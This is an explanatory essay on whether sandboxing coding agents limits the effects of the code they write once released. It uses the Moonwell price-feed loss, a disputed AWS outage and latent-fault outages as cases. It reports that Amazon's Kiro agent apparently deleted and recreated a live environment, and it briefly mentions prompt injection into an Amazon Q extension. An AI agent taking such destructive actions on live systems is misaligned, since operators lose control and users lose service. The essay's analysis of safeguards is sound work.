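# AI-written code after release: how software made in a sandbox acts later on other machines

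## Sandboxes, coding agents and the route from a change to a release

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, writes and runs code over many steps to complete a programming task. Developers often confine it to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what a program or agent can reach while it runs there. If the developers accept the agent's code, the code leaves the sandbox and becomes part of a product that runs on other machines, for other people, sometimes for years. People disagree about how much confining the agent helps make that product safe, and judging this takes some knowledge of how software gets from a programmer's request to the machines that run it.

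### A session with a coding agent

A coding agent is built around a large language model (LLM), a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, including program code. On its own, the model can only produce text. Tools turn it into an agent, as Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) describe in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. Some tools read and edit files, and others run any command a programmer could type into a terminal. Each tool's output is added to the text the model works from, so the result of one step shapes the next.

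Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the AI company's account of how its staff use its models, gives "The export button isn't working, please fix it" as an example of the simple tasks that new employees get. An agent with this request searches the repository, which holds the project's files and their history, for the code behind the button. It reads the relevant files, runs the program to reproduce the failure and changes a few lines. Then it builds the program and reads any error messages from the compiler, which translates code into a form a machine can run. It runs the tests and tries again if any fail. The session ends with a list of changed lines and usually a short explanation.

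Sun and colleagues express this in notation. A task *t* = (*d*, *ℓ*) has a description *d* and a location *ℓ* in the repository *R* where the new code belongs. Given extra instructions *p*, the agent *A* produces an implementation *y* ~ *A*(*R*, *t*, *p*). The sign ~ means that *y* is one draw from a range of possible outputs, so the same request can yield different code the next time. This is why the researchers collect several implementations of every task. The notation omits the machines on which *y* will later run. That is reasonable for an experiment on how agents write code, but it also matches people's tendency to think of such a session as over once the code exists.

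### What a sandbox restricts

An agent that can run any command can delete the wrong folder. The web pages and files it reads may also contain instructions that an attacker put there (prompt injection). Willison (2026), a programmer who has tested many sandboxes and blogs about them, distrusts lists of supposedly safe commands. He prefers to assume that an agent's command could do anything the operating system lets the process do, so he wants the limit enforced outside the agent, where it applies whatever the model produces.

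Such a limit usually starts with files. The agent gets a copy of the repository and a few working folders, but it cannot open the developer's home directory, where access keys are often stored. The mechanism varies even within one company. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, relies on restrictions built into the operating system when it runs on a developer's Mac or Linux computer, while the company's Claude Cowork assistant uses a full virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

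The developer writes an allow-list of the network addresses that code in the sandbox may contact. All the sandbox's traffic passes through a program called a proxy, which blocks connections to any other address.

Credentials, meaning the passwords and keys that open other systems, are harder to protect, because an agent often has to use a key that it should not be able to give away. Willison describes how Deno Sandbox, a hosted service that appeared in February 2026, handles this. The developer registers the key with the service and names the one address that may receive it. Code inside the sandbox has access only to a placeholder. When the code sends a request to the permitted address, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key on the way out, so the agent can use the key without ever holding it. Willison quotes Anthropic giving the same reason for its own design: "if credentials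 never enter the sandbox, they can't be exfiltrated".

Sandboxes can also limit running time and memory. When Deno Sandbox was introduced, a session could last up to 30 minutes and use up to 4 GB of memory. Monty, a cut-down version of Python for running untrusted code, lets the developer cap running time, memory and how deeply a program may call itself.

These restrictions apply to what runs during the session, but not to the list of changed lines, because the developer needs to take that code out of the sandbox to use it. Sandboxes do sometimes leak, as they did in some well-publicised cases in 2026, but the difficulty with released code arises even when the sandbox works perfectly.

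### One change on its way to the user

Suppose the export button belongs to a web-based accounting program, and the agent has repaired it.

The changed lines first go to the project as a proposal, which many projects call a pull request and Google calls a changelist. The developer who ran the agent normally decides whether to submit it, though some teams let the agent submit on its own.

Another engineer then reviews the changed lines and decides whether to approve them, ask for alterations or reject them. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer also checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown.

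Alongside the review, a server runs the project's automated tests. These are small programs that, in this case, might trigger an export and compare the resulting file with the correct one. Whoever wrote them decided beforehand what counts as a pass, so nobody makes that decision when the tests run.

A merge adds a proposed change to a project's main code. A maintainer, someone with the right to alter that code, approves the merge or decides in advance to let the system merge any change that has an approval and passes its tests. After the merge, other programmers build on the repaired button, whether or not they know that an agent repaired it.

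Next, a build system collects the main code, adds the outside libraries it depends on and translates everything into a package that machines can run. Engineers decided what goes into the package when they wrote the build instructions, perhaps years ago. People rarely inspect the finished package.

A release puts a built version of the software on the machines where people use it. A release manager decides when that version goes out and which machines get it first, unless the team uses an automatic schedule. The machines that run a piece of software are called its fleet. An accounting program's fleet may be a dozen servers, and a popular phone app's may be hundreds of millions of phones.

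After release, the code runs every time a customer clicks the export button. The operator of the machines decides what the program can access, and the operator of an accounting service has to let the export function read customers' accounts. The agent that wrote the code probably had only invented accounts in its sandbox.

In most projects, people consider the specific lines an agent wrote at review and merge, and hardly ever again. The people who build, release and operate the software make decisions about whole packages, in which the repaired button may be one change among hundreds.

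### The bounded task and the argument against it

A bounded task is one whose possible effects are limited in advance, so it requires less trust in whoever performs it. Transcribing a recording is a bounded task, but managing a company's bank account is bounded only if somebody caps the payments.

Sandboxing seems to limit the harm a coding agent can do. The agent touches only a copy of the project, so a disastrous session wastes some time and computing power, and the developer can delete the sandbox and start over. The agent's code has no further effect until a person decides to keep it. An employer could give such work to a stranger with a poor reputation if someone competent checked the result.

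The usual benchmarks for coding agents don't include releasing the code. SWE-bench, a standard one, gives a model a real codebase and a real bug report, and the model has to write a change that fixes the bug. The task is complete once the change passes the project's own tests.

People also give coding agents work on live systems. Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of jobs that were training AI models. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. In about two hours, Claude worked through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time and found the obscure debugging flag responsible. The claim that an agent's task is bounded applies to an agent working on a copy in a sandbox, so calling a task like this one bounded would need quite different grounds.

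The argument against that claim grants everything about the session and denies that it carries over to the code:

1. The sandbox limits what the agent can reach during the session.
2. The product of the session, which is code, leaves the sandbox when people merge and release it.
3. The released code runs with the permissions that its new machines give it, and these are not the permissions that the agent had.
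4. Therefore the limits on the session do not limit the effects of the code.

Review, tests, a cautious release and tight permissions on the fleet may each limit the effects of the code after the session has ended, but the sandbox does not. Anyone who calls the task bounded has to name a limit that still applies then.

The obvious candidate is the person who decides what to keep. This is a fair reply, but a reviewer provides a different kind of assurance. A sandbox blocks a forbidden connection whatever the agent was trying to do and whether or not anyone understands the code, whereas a reviewer's decision protects users only as far as the reviewer can tell good code from bad. The label can therefore still apply, but it now depends on human judgement. We need evidence about review, faults and the machines on which the software runs to decide whether the label is still worth having.

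The premises can also be challenged. The claim about permissions depends on how operators set up their machines, and it is weaker where the released program itself runs in a tight sandbox, as code in a web page does. The claim that the code leaves the session is false for drafts that a developer reads and throws away. If nearly all AI-written code were discarded this way, the argument would still be valid but would have little practical importance.

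### How much of the code AI now writes

Much of the code that AI writes is kept. In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of all new code at the company and that engineers approved it (Kanchwala, 2026, *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*). According to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026), the share was 25% in 2024 and 50% in the autumn of 2025. Pichai said engineers now supervise teams of agents instead of prompting a model for each piece of code.

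Anthropic says that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure counts lines merged to production, so it comes closer than most to measuring released code. The company's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimate included scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its method of attributing lines has gaps and because some of the lines not credited to Claude came from other automatic tools rather than people.

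More recently, Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026, as Business Standard reported in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The filing does not support reading this as a rise from 80% to 90% over one summer. Infobae, in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic did not define "contribution", which could mean a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, and did not state how much of the code reaches production without human alteration. Anthropic also acknowledged in the filing that no third party had verified several of its operating metrics.

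The figures for code volume also need careful reading. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. According to the filing, average daily contributions per engineer in the third quarter were more than 45 times the 2024 level. Some of that jump may be real, but the first figure covers code merged by a typical engineer, while the second is an average of undefined contributions. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

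Outsiders have disputed such claims before. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Some months later, press reports said he had claimed this was already true at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that it was not. Google and Anthropic both report their own figures, and high figures help promote the kind of AI they sell.

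Outside the laboratories, reported shares of AI-written code have been lower. Fortune (2026) compared the laboratories' claims with Microsoft's estimate of about 30% in April 2025 and a study published in *Science* in January 2026, which found that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions in the United States on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. The *Science* figure is more independent because it does not come from a company describing its own work. In a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by Sonar, which makes tools for checking code, the average estimate for 2025 was 42%, but respondents were counting code that AI had "generated or significantly assisted", a looser standard. EconoTimes, in *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), concluded that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

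In a 2026 survey cited by Sun and colleagues, 68% of over 15,000 professional developers used coding agents at work every day. GitHub received roughly one billion commits, or saved sets of changes, in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week. Anthropic links the increase to AI, but commit counts don't show how much of the code agents wrote or how much of it was released rather than abandoned.

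Pichai has since said that the share of AI-written code is no longer a meaningful measure, according to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes' is the wrong question*. He instead cited 30% more changelists and about a third fewer rollbacks in the four weeks since Google gave its engineers a new coding tool, Argon. Rollbacks are a more useful measure here because they reverse changes that the company has already accepted. But engineers roll back a change only when somebody has noticed a problem with it, and four weeks is a short time for problems to appear.

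## How merged code gains the power to act

Merged code changes nothing outside the repository until a machine runs it, and then it can change only what the machine's operator allows. Code running with that permission is an actuator, the engineering term for anything that turns a decision or signal into a change in the world. A motor that closes a valve is an actuator, and so is a payroll program with permission to pay salaries.

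### The actuator argument

A coding agent in a sandbox has no access to the payroll, but it may write instructions that the payroll program will follow next month. A delayed action is any effect the agent's code has after the session ends. How much harm it can do depends on the instructions in the code and the permissions the operator grants. The agent has a large influence on the instructions, while the operator grants permissions to whole programs, usually without considering the agent's code. For example, if an agent repairs the export button in a program that can already read customers' accounts, its code can read those accounts from the first click after release, without anyone granting access again.

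Suppose that, while repairing the button, the agent dropped the condition that limits an export to the customer who asked for it. The sandbox holds only one invented customer, so the exported file contains the right accounts and the tests pass. On the live server, the same code gives every customer's accounts to anyone who clicks the button. The sandbox kept the agent away from real accounts, as intended, but that also kept the tests from revealing the mistake.

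Merged code differs from written advice because a computer carries it out as written, every time, while a person reads advice before using it. A wrong figure in an engineering handbook can bring down a bridge, but an engineer may first notice that the figure looks odd, and nobody would say that the handbook's author built the bridge. The people who choose to merge and release code probably bear most of the responsibility for what follows. After that one decision, though, the code handles thousands of cases that nobody looks at.

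The argument doesn't show that harm is likely. A program that only has permission to draw charts has little power to cause harm, however badly an agent wrote it.

### The session and the running program

For the export button, the two situations compare as follows.

| | The agent's session | The running program |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | A copy of the repository, some working folders and a short list of network addresses | Whatever the operator grants, including customers' real accounts |
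| Inputs | The request, the project's files and invented test data | Anything that customers and other systems send |
| Who is watching | A developer, who follows the session or at least reads the result | Often nobody, apart from alarms that engineers set up beforehand |
| How long it runs | Minutes or hours | Until somebody replaces it, perhaps years later |
| What stops it | A time limit, or the developer closing the session | An operator who notices a fault and has the power to intervene |

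Mistakes are usually easier to undo during an agent's session than after the code is released, though some agents work for days and some programs run only once, in front of the person who asked for them. A developer who sees the agent deleting the wrong files can discard the sandbox's copy. If a released program exports faulty files, its operator can restore the previous version but can't recall the files that customers have already downloaded.

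### Two sets of permissions

Let *S* be the set of actions that the sandbox permits during the session, and *D* the set of actions that the operator permits the deployed program. If the sandbox works, everything the agent does lies in *S*. If the controls on the live machine work, everything the program does lies in *D*. The limit on the session would also limit the program if

*D* ⊆ *S*,

that is, if the program could do nothing that the sandbox had not already allowed. No sandbox guarantees this. The developer draws up *S* to protect the developer's own machine and keys, while the operator draws up *D* so that the program can do its work. In the accounting example, neither set contains the other. The agent may edit source files and run a compiler, which the live server has no reason to allow, and the server may read real accounts, which the sandbox forbids. Tightening *S* until the agent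 could do nothing except write a single file would leave *D* exactly as it was.

*D* sometimes lies within *S*. For example, an analyst may ask an agent for a short script, run it in the same sandbox and keep only the resulting chart. The sandbox then limits the code as well as the agent, so the actuator argument does not apply.

Isolation was meant to provide only a limited guarantee. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives confidential data to a service, a program that somebody else wrote, and wants to be sure it cannot pass the data to the service's owner. The service might save the data in a file for its owner to collect later, hide a few bits of it in the bill, or signal to another program by varying how heavily it loads the machine. Lampson called the task of blocking all such routes the confinement problem.

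He offered several rules for solving it. Total isolation, which bars a confined program from calling any other program, is sufficient but impractical. A weaker rule, transitivity, lets a confined program call others that are trusted or also confined. For channels that have to stay open, such as the bill, he proposed masking, in which the customer determines what goes into the channel, for instance by calculating the bill in advance from published rates.

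A developer has to leave a coding agent some freedom over the code it writes, because a developer who could determine every line beforehand would have no use for the agent. The developer can limit that freedom by specifying which files may change or which tests the code must pass.

Lampson also observed that confinement is a constraint someone can impose when a program runs, "not an intrinsic property of a program." The sandbox therefore doesn't move with the code to another machine. Whoever runs the code there has to confine it again, with different rules, because it now has different work to do.

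Lampson acknowledged that confinement does not prevent a second kind of injury, in which the service leaks nothing but fails to do what its maker promised. He saw no general technical remedy for this short of certifying the program, which means establishing that the code is correct. He noted that the customer at least has the wrong outputs and can use them to claim compensation. This assumes that the customer sees the outputs before much depends on them, but in released software other programs often receive them first.

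### The Moonwell price feed

In February 2026, this happened to Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending platform. Smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, hold the deposits and apply the lending rules in place of a loan officer. A borrower deposits one currency as collateral and borrows another. If the collateral becomes worth too little to cover the debt, anyone may repay part of the debt and take collateral in return. This is called liquidation, and bots compete to do it first.

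The contracts get their prices from an oracle, a program that supplies a blockchain with outside data. These prices determine whose collateral the bots may take, so the oracle can cause people to lose collateral even though it only outputs a number.

One of the currencies that Moonwell accepted was cbETH, a token that stands for a holding of ether plus the rewards it has earned. One cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether, so the oracle should have calculated

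price of cbETH in dollars = (ether per cbETH) × (dollars per ether).

Moonwell's oracle was supposed to calculate the dollar price of cbETH by multiplying the exchange rate between cbETH and ether by the price of ether. At the time, cbETH was worth roughly $2,200, which implies an ether price of about $1,960. According to Moonwell's post-mortem, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, a new configuration used only the exchange rate, so the oracle reported a price of about $1.12.

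The fault came in with pull request 578, a routine change to how Moonwell's remaining markets on two blockchain networks read their prices. A regular contributor submitted it, and the commit listed Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. Rekt's *Moonwell*, by an anonymous author, gives the fullest account of what happened next. GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, reviewed all four changed files and left four comments. Human reviewers approved the change, and the project merged it. The token holders who decide what the platform's contracts do then voted on it, with 99.1% in favour.

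The system put the proposal into effect at 18:01 UTC on 15 February. The missing multiplication had harmed nobody until then, but now the contracts acted on the wrong price. Bots began to liquidate loans within the same block, the batch of transactions that the network processes together. A bot could repay about a dollar of debt and take a cbETH worth $2,200. Bots took 1,096 cbETH in total. Some users also exploited the error by depositing a little collateral and borrowing cbETH at the false price.

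Anthias Labs, Moonwell's risk manager, noticed within four minutes and cut the limit on borrowing cbETH to almost nothing. The liquidations continued because only a correct price could stop them. Changing the oracle required a vote and a timelock, an enforced wait between approving a change and carrying it out. Together these took five days, and according to the post-mortem, nobody could bypass them.

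The platform was left with $1.78 million of bad debt, meaning loans that the remaining collateral no longer covered. Moonwell put borrowers' own losses, a separate figure, at about $2.68 million across roughly 181 people, according to MPost's *Moonwell Introduces Recovery Plan And DAO Consolidation Strategy After Oracle Misconfiguration Incident* (2026). Moonwell's recovery plan offered them around $310,000 at first and the rest out of future revenue. Lampson's consolation applied here, since the wrong outputs were on public record, but compensation was slow and depended on further votes.

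The AI's share of the blame is less clear than the headlines suggested. ForkLog reported that Pashov, a smart contract auditor, posted on 17 February that Claude Opus 4.6 "wrote vulnerable code". The co-author note shows that Claude worked on the change, but not that it wrote the faulty price configuration. Rekt concludes that the AI made the error, but its own list of Claude's contributions does not support that. The list consists of small repairs elsewhere, such as better handling of certain number types and a check that a price is greater than zero, which a price of $1.12 passes. Rekt's claim that neither Claude nor Copilot flagged the fault, and that the human reviewers missed it too, is better supported.

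Pashov later softened his criticism. According to Web3 Is Going Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, he accepted that even senior developers could have made the same mistake, and he faulted the project for not testing rigorously enough. Mikko Ohtamaa of Trading Strategy, a company that builds tools for automated trading, said that an automated integration test, which runs the parts of a system together, catches this kind of error whoever wrote the code. He noted that Moonwell had tests, but none that checked whether a price was sensible.

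A test that compared the new cbETH price with the market price would have failed at once, and the project could have run it before the vote. But somebody would have had to think of the test, which would have checked the code the session produced. No restriction on the session itself could have replaced it, because any useful sandbox permits writing an incomplete formula into a project file.

Oracles have failed in the same way with no sign of AI involvement. In November 2025, an oracle used by Moonwell valued a single token at about 1.65 million ether. An attacker began borrowing against it within 30 seconds, and the platform was left with almost $3.7 million of bad debt, according to Web3 Is Going Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*. At Inverse Finance, another lender, governance approved a new price feed for WBTC, a token that tracks bitcoin.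 Blockchains store amounts as whole numbers, with a separate setting for the number of decimal places. The proposal set this to 18 instead of 8, so the feed understated the price by a factor of 10<sup>10</sup>, according to the lender's *Fix WBTC FiRM Price Feed and Return Whitehatted Funds*. The lender's own contributors stepped in to secure the funds at risk.

Moonwell lost almost $9 million more in August 2026, when an attacker manipulated the price of another token (Harrison, 2026, *Moonwell's latest $9M attack marks four incidents in a year*). Harrison doesn't attribute that attack to AI-written code. Moonwell had trouble with prices before and after pull request 578, so its record is a poor basis for claims about how often AI makes such mistakes. The February case does show that an AI model with no access to anybody's money can contribute to a change that can control that money as soon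 as other people put it into effect.

### An agent acting on a live system

The Moonwell code had to be merged and pass a vote before it could affect anyone. An agent with access to a live system can do harm during the session. This appears to have happened at Amazon in December 2025, although the company disputes this account.

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that a system at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had been down for 13 hours. The newspaper said engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make changes, and the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without human intervention. The report relied on four people familiar with the matter, according to GeekWire, which set out both sides of the dispute.

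Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed "misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. It called the interruption brief but gave no duration. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event took place elsewhere in Amazon.

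Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the report that Kiro deleted a live environment, as TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out. The sources for the deletion are anonymous, and Amazon sells Kiro, so neither account is easy to accept without question.

The two sides disagree less about permissions. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had been using "a role with broader permissions than expected". Amazon therefore sees the incident as a problem of access control, which any tool or manual action could have caused. That may be true, and it is consistent with the actuator argument, because it means the harm depended on what the agent's commands had permission to change, regardless of what produced them.

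The Kiro incident can be described with one set of permissions, *S*, which limited what the agent could do in its session. Because the agent acted directly on the live system, *S* also limited the damage. A smaller *S* would have helped there but would have made no difference at Moonwell. When people call a coding task bounded, they usually want to rule out accidents like Kiro's, which a good sandbox does prevent.

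After the incident, Amazon required peer review for access to live systems. The Stack noted that Amazon had not said who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally should not be able to run commands on live systems, with or without AI.

### Giving running code the least permission it needs

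Middleton's advice follows least privilege, an old rule in computer security that each person and program should have only the permissions the job requires. Operators can apply this rule to released code as well as to people and agents. Applying it to released code shrinks *D*, which no sandbox around the agent can do.

In the case of the faulty export, the operator can let the export function read only the logged-in customer's accounts. The database then rejects the overbroad request, and the customer gets an error message instead of other people's records. This works even if the operator doesn't suspect that the agent made a mistake.

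Narrower permissions would probably have prevented the Kiro outage too, if the reported deletion happened. They also matter on the machines that build software. In 2025, a malicious prompt injection got into a released extension for Amazon Q, another Amazon AI coding tool. According to TechTarget, AWS traced this to an overly broad GitHub access token in the project's build configuration.

The rule helps less when the dangerous action is the program's job. Moonwell could deny its oracle permission to move deposits or change interest rates, but the oracle still had to set prices. Since the operator doesn't know market conditions in advance, the permissions have to allow every price that might turn out to be correct. A faulty program can therefore report a wrong price without exceeding its permissions, as long as that price would be right under other conditions. Permissions can limit the kinds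 of action a program takes, but they can't ensure that an action is right in a particular case, which is the problem that Lampson set aside.

A narrow permission can also allow large changes. In *Switching all Moonbeam Markets to using API3's Data Feeds*, Connor (2025) proposed moving Moonwell's markets on one network to a different supplier of price data, which would "simply involve changing the addresses" from which the contracts read their prices. Someone who can edit only those addresses can reprice every asset in those markets.

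An operator can also limit the values themselves. A rule that rejected any fall of more than, say, 30% in an hour would have stopped the cbETH price, which dropped by about 99.9%. Ohtamaa also complained that Moonwell had no check for sensible prices in its live system or its tests. But cryptocurrencies do sometimes collapse, so a limit tight enough to catch most errors will occasionally reject a true price. The platform will then keep lending against collateral that has lost its value.

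Small errors can also be expensive. In March 2026, the lending platform Aave undervalued a token called wstETH by about 2.85%, which triggered roughly $26 million of liquidations, according to Miller (2026), in *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations*. Many of the borrowers had borrowed nearly as much as their collateral allowed, so a slight fall in its valuation was enough to trigger liquidation. The fault lay in a safeguard against inflated prices that caps how high the price of such a token can go. Chaos Labs, a risk management firm, traced the fault to a stored exchange rate that did not match its timestamp. The safeguard could override a price, so it was an actuator too, and its own code had to be correct. Miller does not mention AI-written code.

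Least privilege also restricts the people who respond when something goes wrong. An earlier Moonwell proposal describes a role called Cap Guardian that let the risk manager at the time change the limits on deposits and borrowing. A similar role would explain why Anthias Labs could cut the borrowing limit within minutes but could not change the price. Permission to correct prices directly would have let the firm end the liquidations that evening, but it would also have let the firm, or anyone who stole its keys, misprice every asset on the platform without a vote.

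## Why released code can fail months after review

The wrong price in Moonwell's oracle began to cost people money within a block of taking effect, but other faults cause no failure for months or years. A latent fault is a defect in running software that has not yet caused a failure. Its trigger is the condition that makes it cause one, such as a heavy load or a particular date. Until the trigger occurs, the faulty program behaves like a correct one, so the fault can go unnoticed through the session, the review and the release.

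### Kinds of trigger

The repaired export button could contain any of these faults and still give every customer a correct file for months.

| Trigger | How the export could fail |
|---|---|
| Load | The code builds each file in memory, and the server runs out when hundreds of customers export at the end of the tax year. |
| Date | The code assumes that every year has 365 days, so it drops the last day of 2028. |
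| Unusual input | A customer's name contains a comma, which splits one column into two. |
| New hardware | Two tasks write to the same file. They never overlapped on the old server, but they do on one with more processor cores. |
| Changed setting | An administrator switches the server to German, and amounts come out with commas in place of decimal points. |
| Change in other software | A bank updates its import program, which now rejects the date format that the export uses. |

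Dates are the only triggers here whose timing engineers can know in advance. Many older programs store the time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, in a format that can't go past 19 January 2038. Engineers can look for that fault today, but they can't predict when a server's load will pass a limit they don't know about.

Some failures happen only when two triggers coincide. For four hours on 1 June 2026, some people could not set up extra login checks for their Microsoft accounts. According to Microsoft's customer notice *MO1329260* (2026), a changed cache setting had forced the company to switch the service to other infrastructure. European traffic peaked during the switch, and the service ran short of processing power and memory.

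A changed setting can also expose a fault in the software meant to check settings. In October 2025, Azure Front Door, which routes traffic to many websites and to Microsoft's own services, failed for more than eight hours. Microsoft confirmed that an inadvertent configuration change triggered the failure, according to Boston University's *RESOLVED* (2025), a notice to the university's users. CRN's *Microsoft's Eight-Hour Azure Outage* reported that a software defect had let the faulty configuration through. Neither account attributes the defect to AI-written code.

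### What the changed lines leave out

Whether a piece of code fails depends on the conditions it runs under, including the input, the load, the machine, the settings and the version of every other program involved. The code fails the first time it runs under a combination of these that triggers a fault. A passing test shows that the code does not fail under one combination, at least on that run, while a reviewer tries to work out from reading the code which combinations would make it fail.

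A reviewer can find some faults by reading the code. If a change lets customers export their account data as a CSV file, the reviewer may well notice that a comma in a customer's name could break the columns, because the lines that write the columns are on the screen. But whether the export runs out of memory depends on how many customers use it at once next spring, how large their accounts are by then, and what else the server is running. None of this is in the changed lines, and some of it hasn't happened yet, so a reviewer can understand every line and still approve code that will fail.

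Good reviewers ask what happens under heavy load, and this sometimes catches problems. But the answer is a number, and getting it usually takes a test with a machine and traffic that match real use, so somebody still has to guess what that traffic will be.

Code that is correct in one program can also be wrong in another. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, gives an example in *When "idle" isn't idle* (2026). The CUBIC algorithm limits how much data a computer may have in transit, raising the limit while the network looks healthy and cutting it when data goes missing. Linux developers had changed CUBIC to fix a real problem in TCP, the older of two protocols that carry web traffic. Cloudflare copied the fix into quiche, its software for the newer protocol, QUIC. In quiche, the limit could get permanently stuck at its minimum after heavy losses early in a connection. A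 reviewer who compared the copied lines with the Linux original would have found a sound fix.

An automated test exposed the fault by downloading a 10 MB file while discarding 30% of the data packets at random for the first two seconds, and none after that. The download should have taken four or five seconds, but it exceeded the test's ten-second limit in 61% of runs. Cloudflare calls such bugs "undetectable by static review" (reading the code without running it). That may be a little strong, since someone who knew both protocols well might have found the bug by reading the code. But few tests of such algorithms cover recovery from a collapse, and even this one passed 39% of the time. If the runs were independent, the faulty code would have passed three in a row about 6% of the time (0.39<sup>3</sup>). Cloudflare does not mention AI-written code.

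A coding agent's own tests have the same weakness. A sandbox with one small machine, invented data and no other users may be far from *F* even when the live server will reach *F* within a week.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, people around the world lost access to their email for most of a day because of a change that Microsoft had released in July. Microsoft called the cause "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI" (IBTimes Australia, *Microsoft Outage Explained*, 2026), so the outage illustrates how released code can fail months later but is not evidence about AI-written code.

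The fault lay in the gateway servers, which receive connections from programs such as Outlook and pass them on to Microsoft's services. In July, Microsoft began installing a fix written specifically for these servers. The fix had passed the company's load tests, and engineers rolled it out worldwide over several weeks so that they could stop if anything went wrong. Microsoft noticed no harm during the rollout or for more than three months after it was complete.

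A gradual rollout protects users only from faults that are triggered while it lasts. The same is true of a canary release, which tries a new version on a small part of the fleet before the rest receives it. Several weeks is a fairly long trial, but the fault in the July fix was not triggered until an unusual day in November.

The defect caused lock contention. A lock lets only one task at a time use a piece of shared data while the others wait. This works well if the waits are short. Under certain traffic, tasks on the gateway servers arrived faster than the lock could let them through. The queue grew, used up memory and processing power, and eventually stopped the servers from responding.

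More processor cores made this worse because a server with more cores can start more tasks at once, all of which then queue for the same lock. Microsoft's load tests had mostly used weaker machines with fewer cores, according to a statement by Charles Lamanna, the executive responsible, in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). This defect could make a stronger machine fail under a load that a weaker one handled, so passing those tests did not show that stronger servers would work. The tests also used a different mix of traffic from what the servers received in November.

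In its final post-incident report of 20 November, Microsoft (2026) named three conditions that together triggered the defect. Extra traffic was the first to have an effect on the day of the incident. At 01:07 UTC, a routing problem in the eastern United States caused connections to Teams, the company's chat and meeting service, to time out. As a routine precaution, an automatic system moved the Teams traffic to a gateway that also served Exchange Online, the email service. The shared gateway handled the load for about 15 hours.

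Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was also out of service. Lamanna first attributed this to an unrelated issue from the previous day. In its final report, Microsoft instead attributed it to the routine installation of the latest version of the service, as IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* explains. Microsoft said the missing capacity would not have caused an outage by itself.

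Then, as North America reached its daily peak, gateway servers began to fail from 16:20 UTC. The traffic management system sent their connections to other servers, which is the right response when one machine breaks. But the other servers had the same defect, as Teknófilo's *Por qué cayó Microsoft 365* pointed out, so each diversion pushed more of them towards failure. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the North American gateway servers had stopped responding. Barriers meant to keep the failure within one group of servers did not work, and the diverted traffic spread it to other regions.

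Some rough arithmetic shows why it took all three conditions. Suppose the defect makes a server seize up at 100 units of traffic, and an ordinary load is 60. Taking away 14% of the servers divides the same traffic among the remaining 86%. Suppose also that Teams adds 20% and the North American peak adds 25%. Apart from the 14%, these figures are invented. The load on each server is then

60 ÷ 0.86 × 1.20 × 1.25 ≈ 105,

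which is just over the limit. Without any one of the three conditions, the load would reach 90 at most and nobody would learn that the limit existed. Once a tenth of the servers have failed, the rest carry about 116 units each, and the failures feed themselves.

If a server without the defect could handle 150 units, it would have run through the same day without trouble. This fits Microsoft's statement that the three conditions together were "within normal operating parameters". The defect had lowered a limit that the servers hadn't yet reached, so it caused no visible problems from July through October.

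If Microsoft already had gateway servers with many cores in July, it could have run its load tests on them to look for the bug. The traffic was harder to foresee because it depended on a routing problem that occurred four months later. A test that pushed the newest machines well past any expected load, with several kinds of traffic, would have had the best chance of finding the bug sooner. A reviewer could have asked for that test, but would have needed some reason to suspect the lock.

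### Why the old fault was hard to undo

The engineers took three hours, until 19:20 UTC, to establish that the problem was a shortage of working servers, not a surge in traffic, according to El Cronista (2026). They exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 group chats. In a memo that Reuters reviewed, Amanda Silver, a Microsoft vice-president, later described the response as a "fog of war" because the diagnostic data was scattered across several systems.

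Engineers usually fix a bad release by rolling back to the previous version, but this defect was more than three months old, so the recent versions contained it too. Going back to a version from before July would presumably have undone months of other work. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reported that Microsoft's normal rollback tools couldn't reverse the old change quickly, so engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier connection-handling code.

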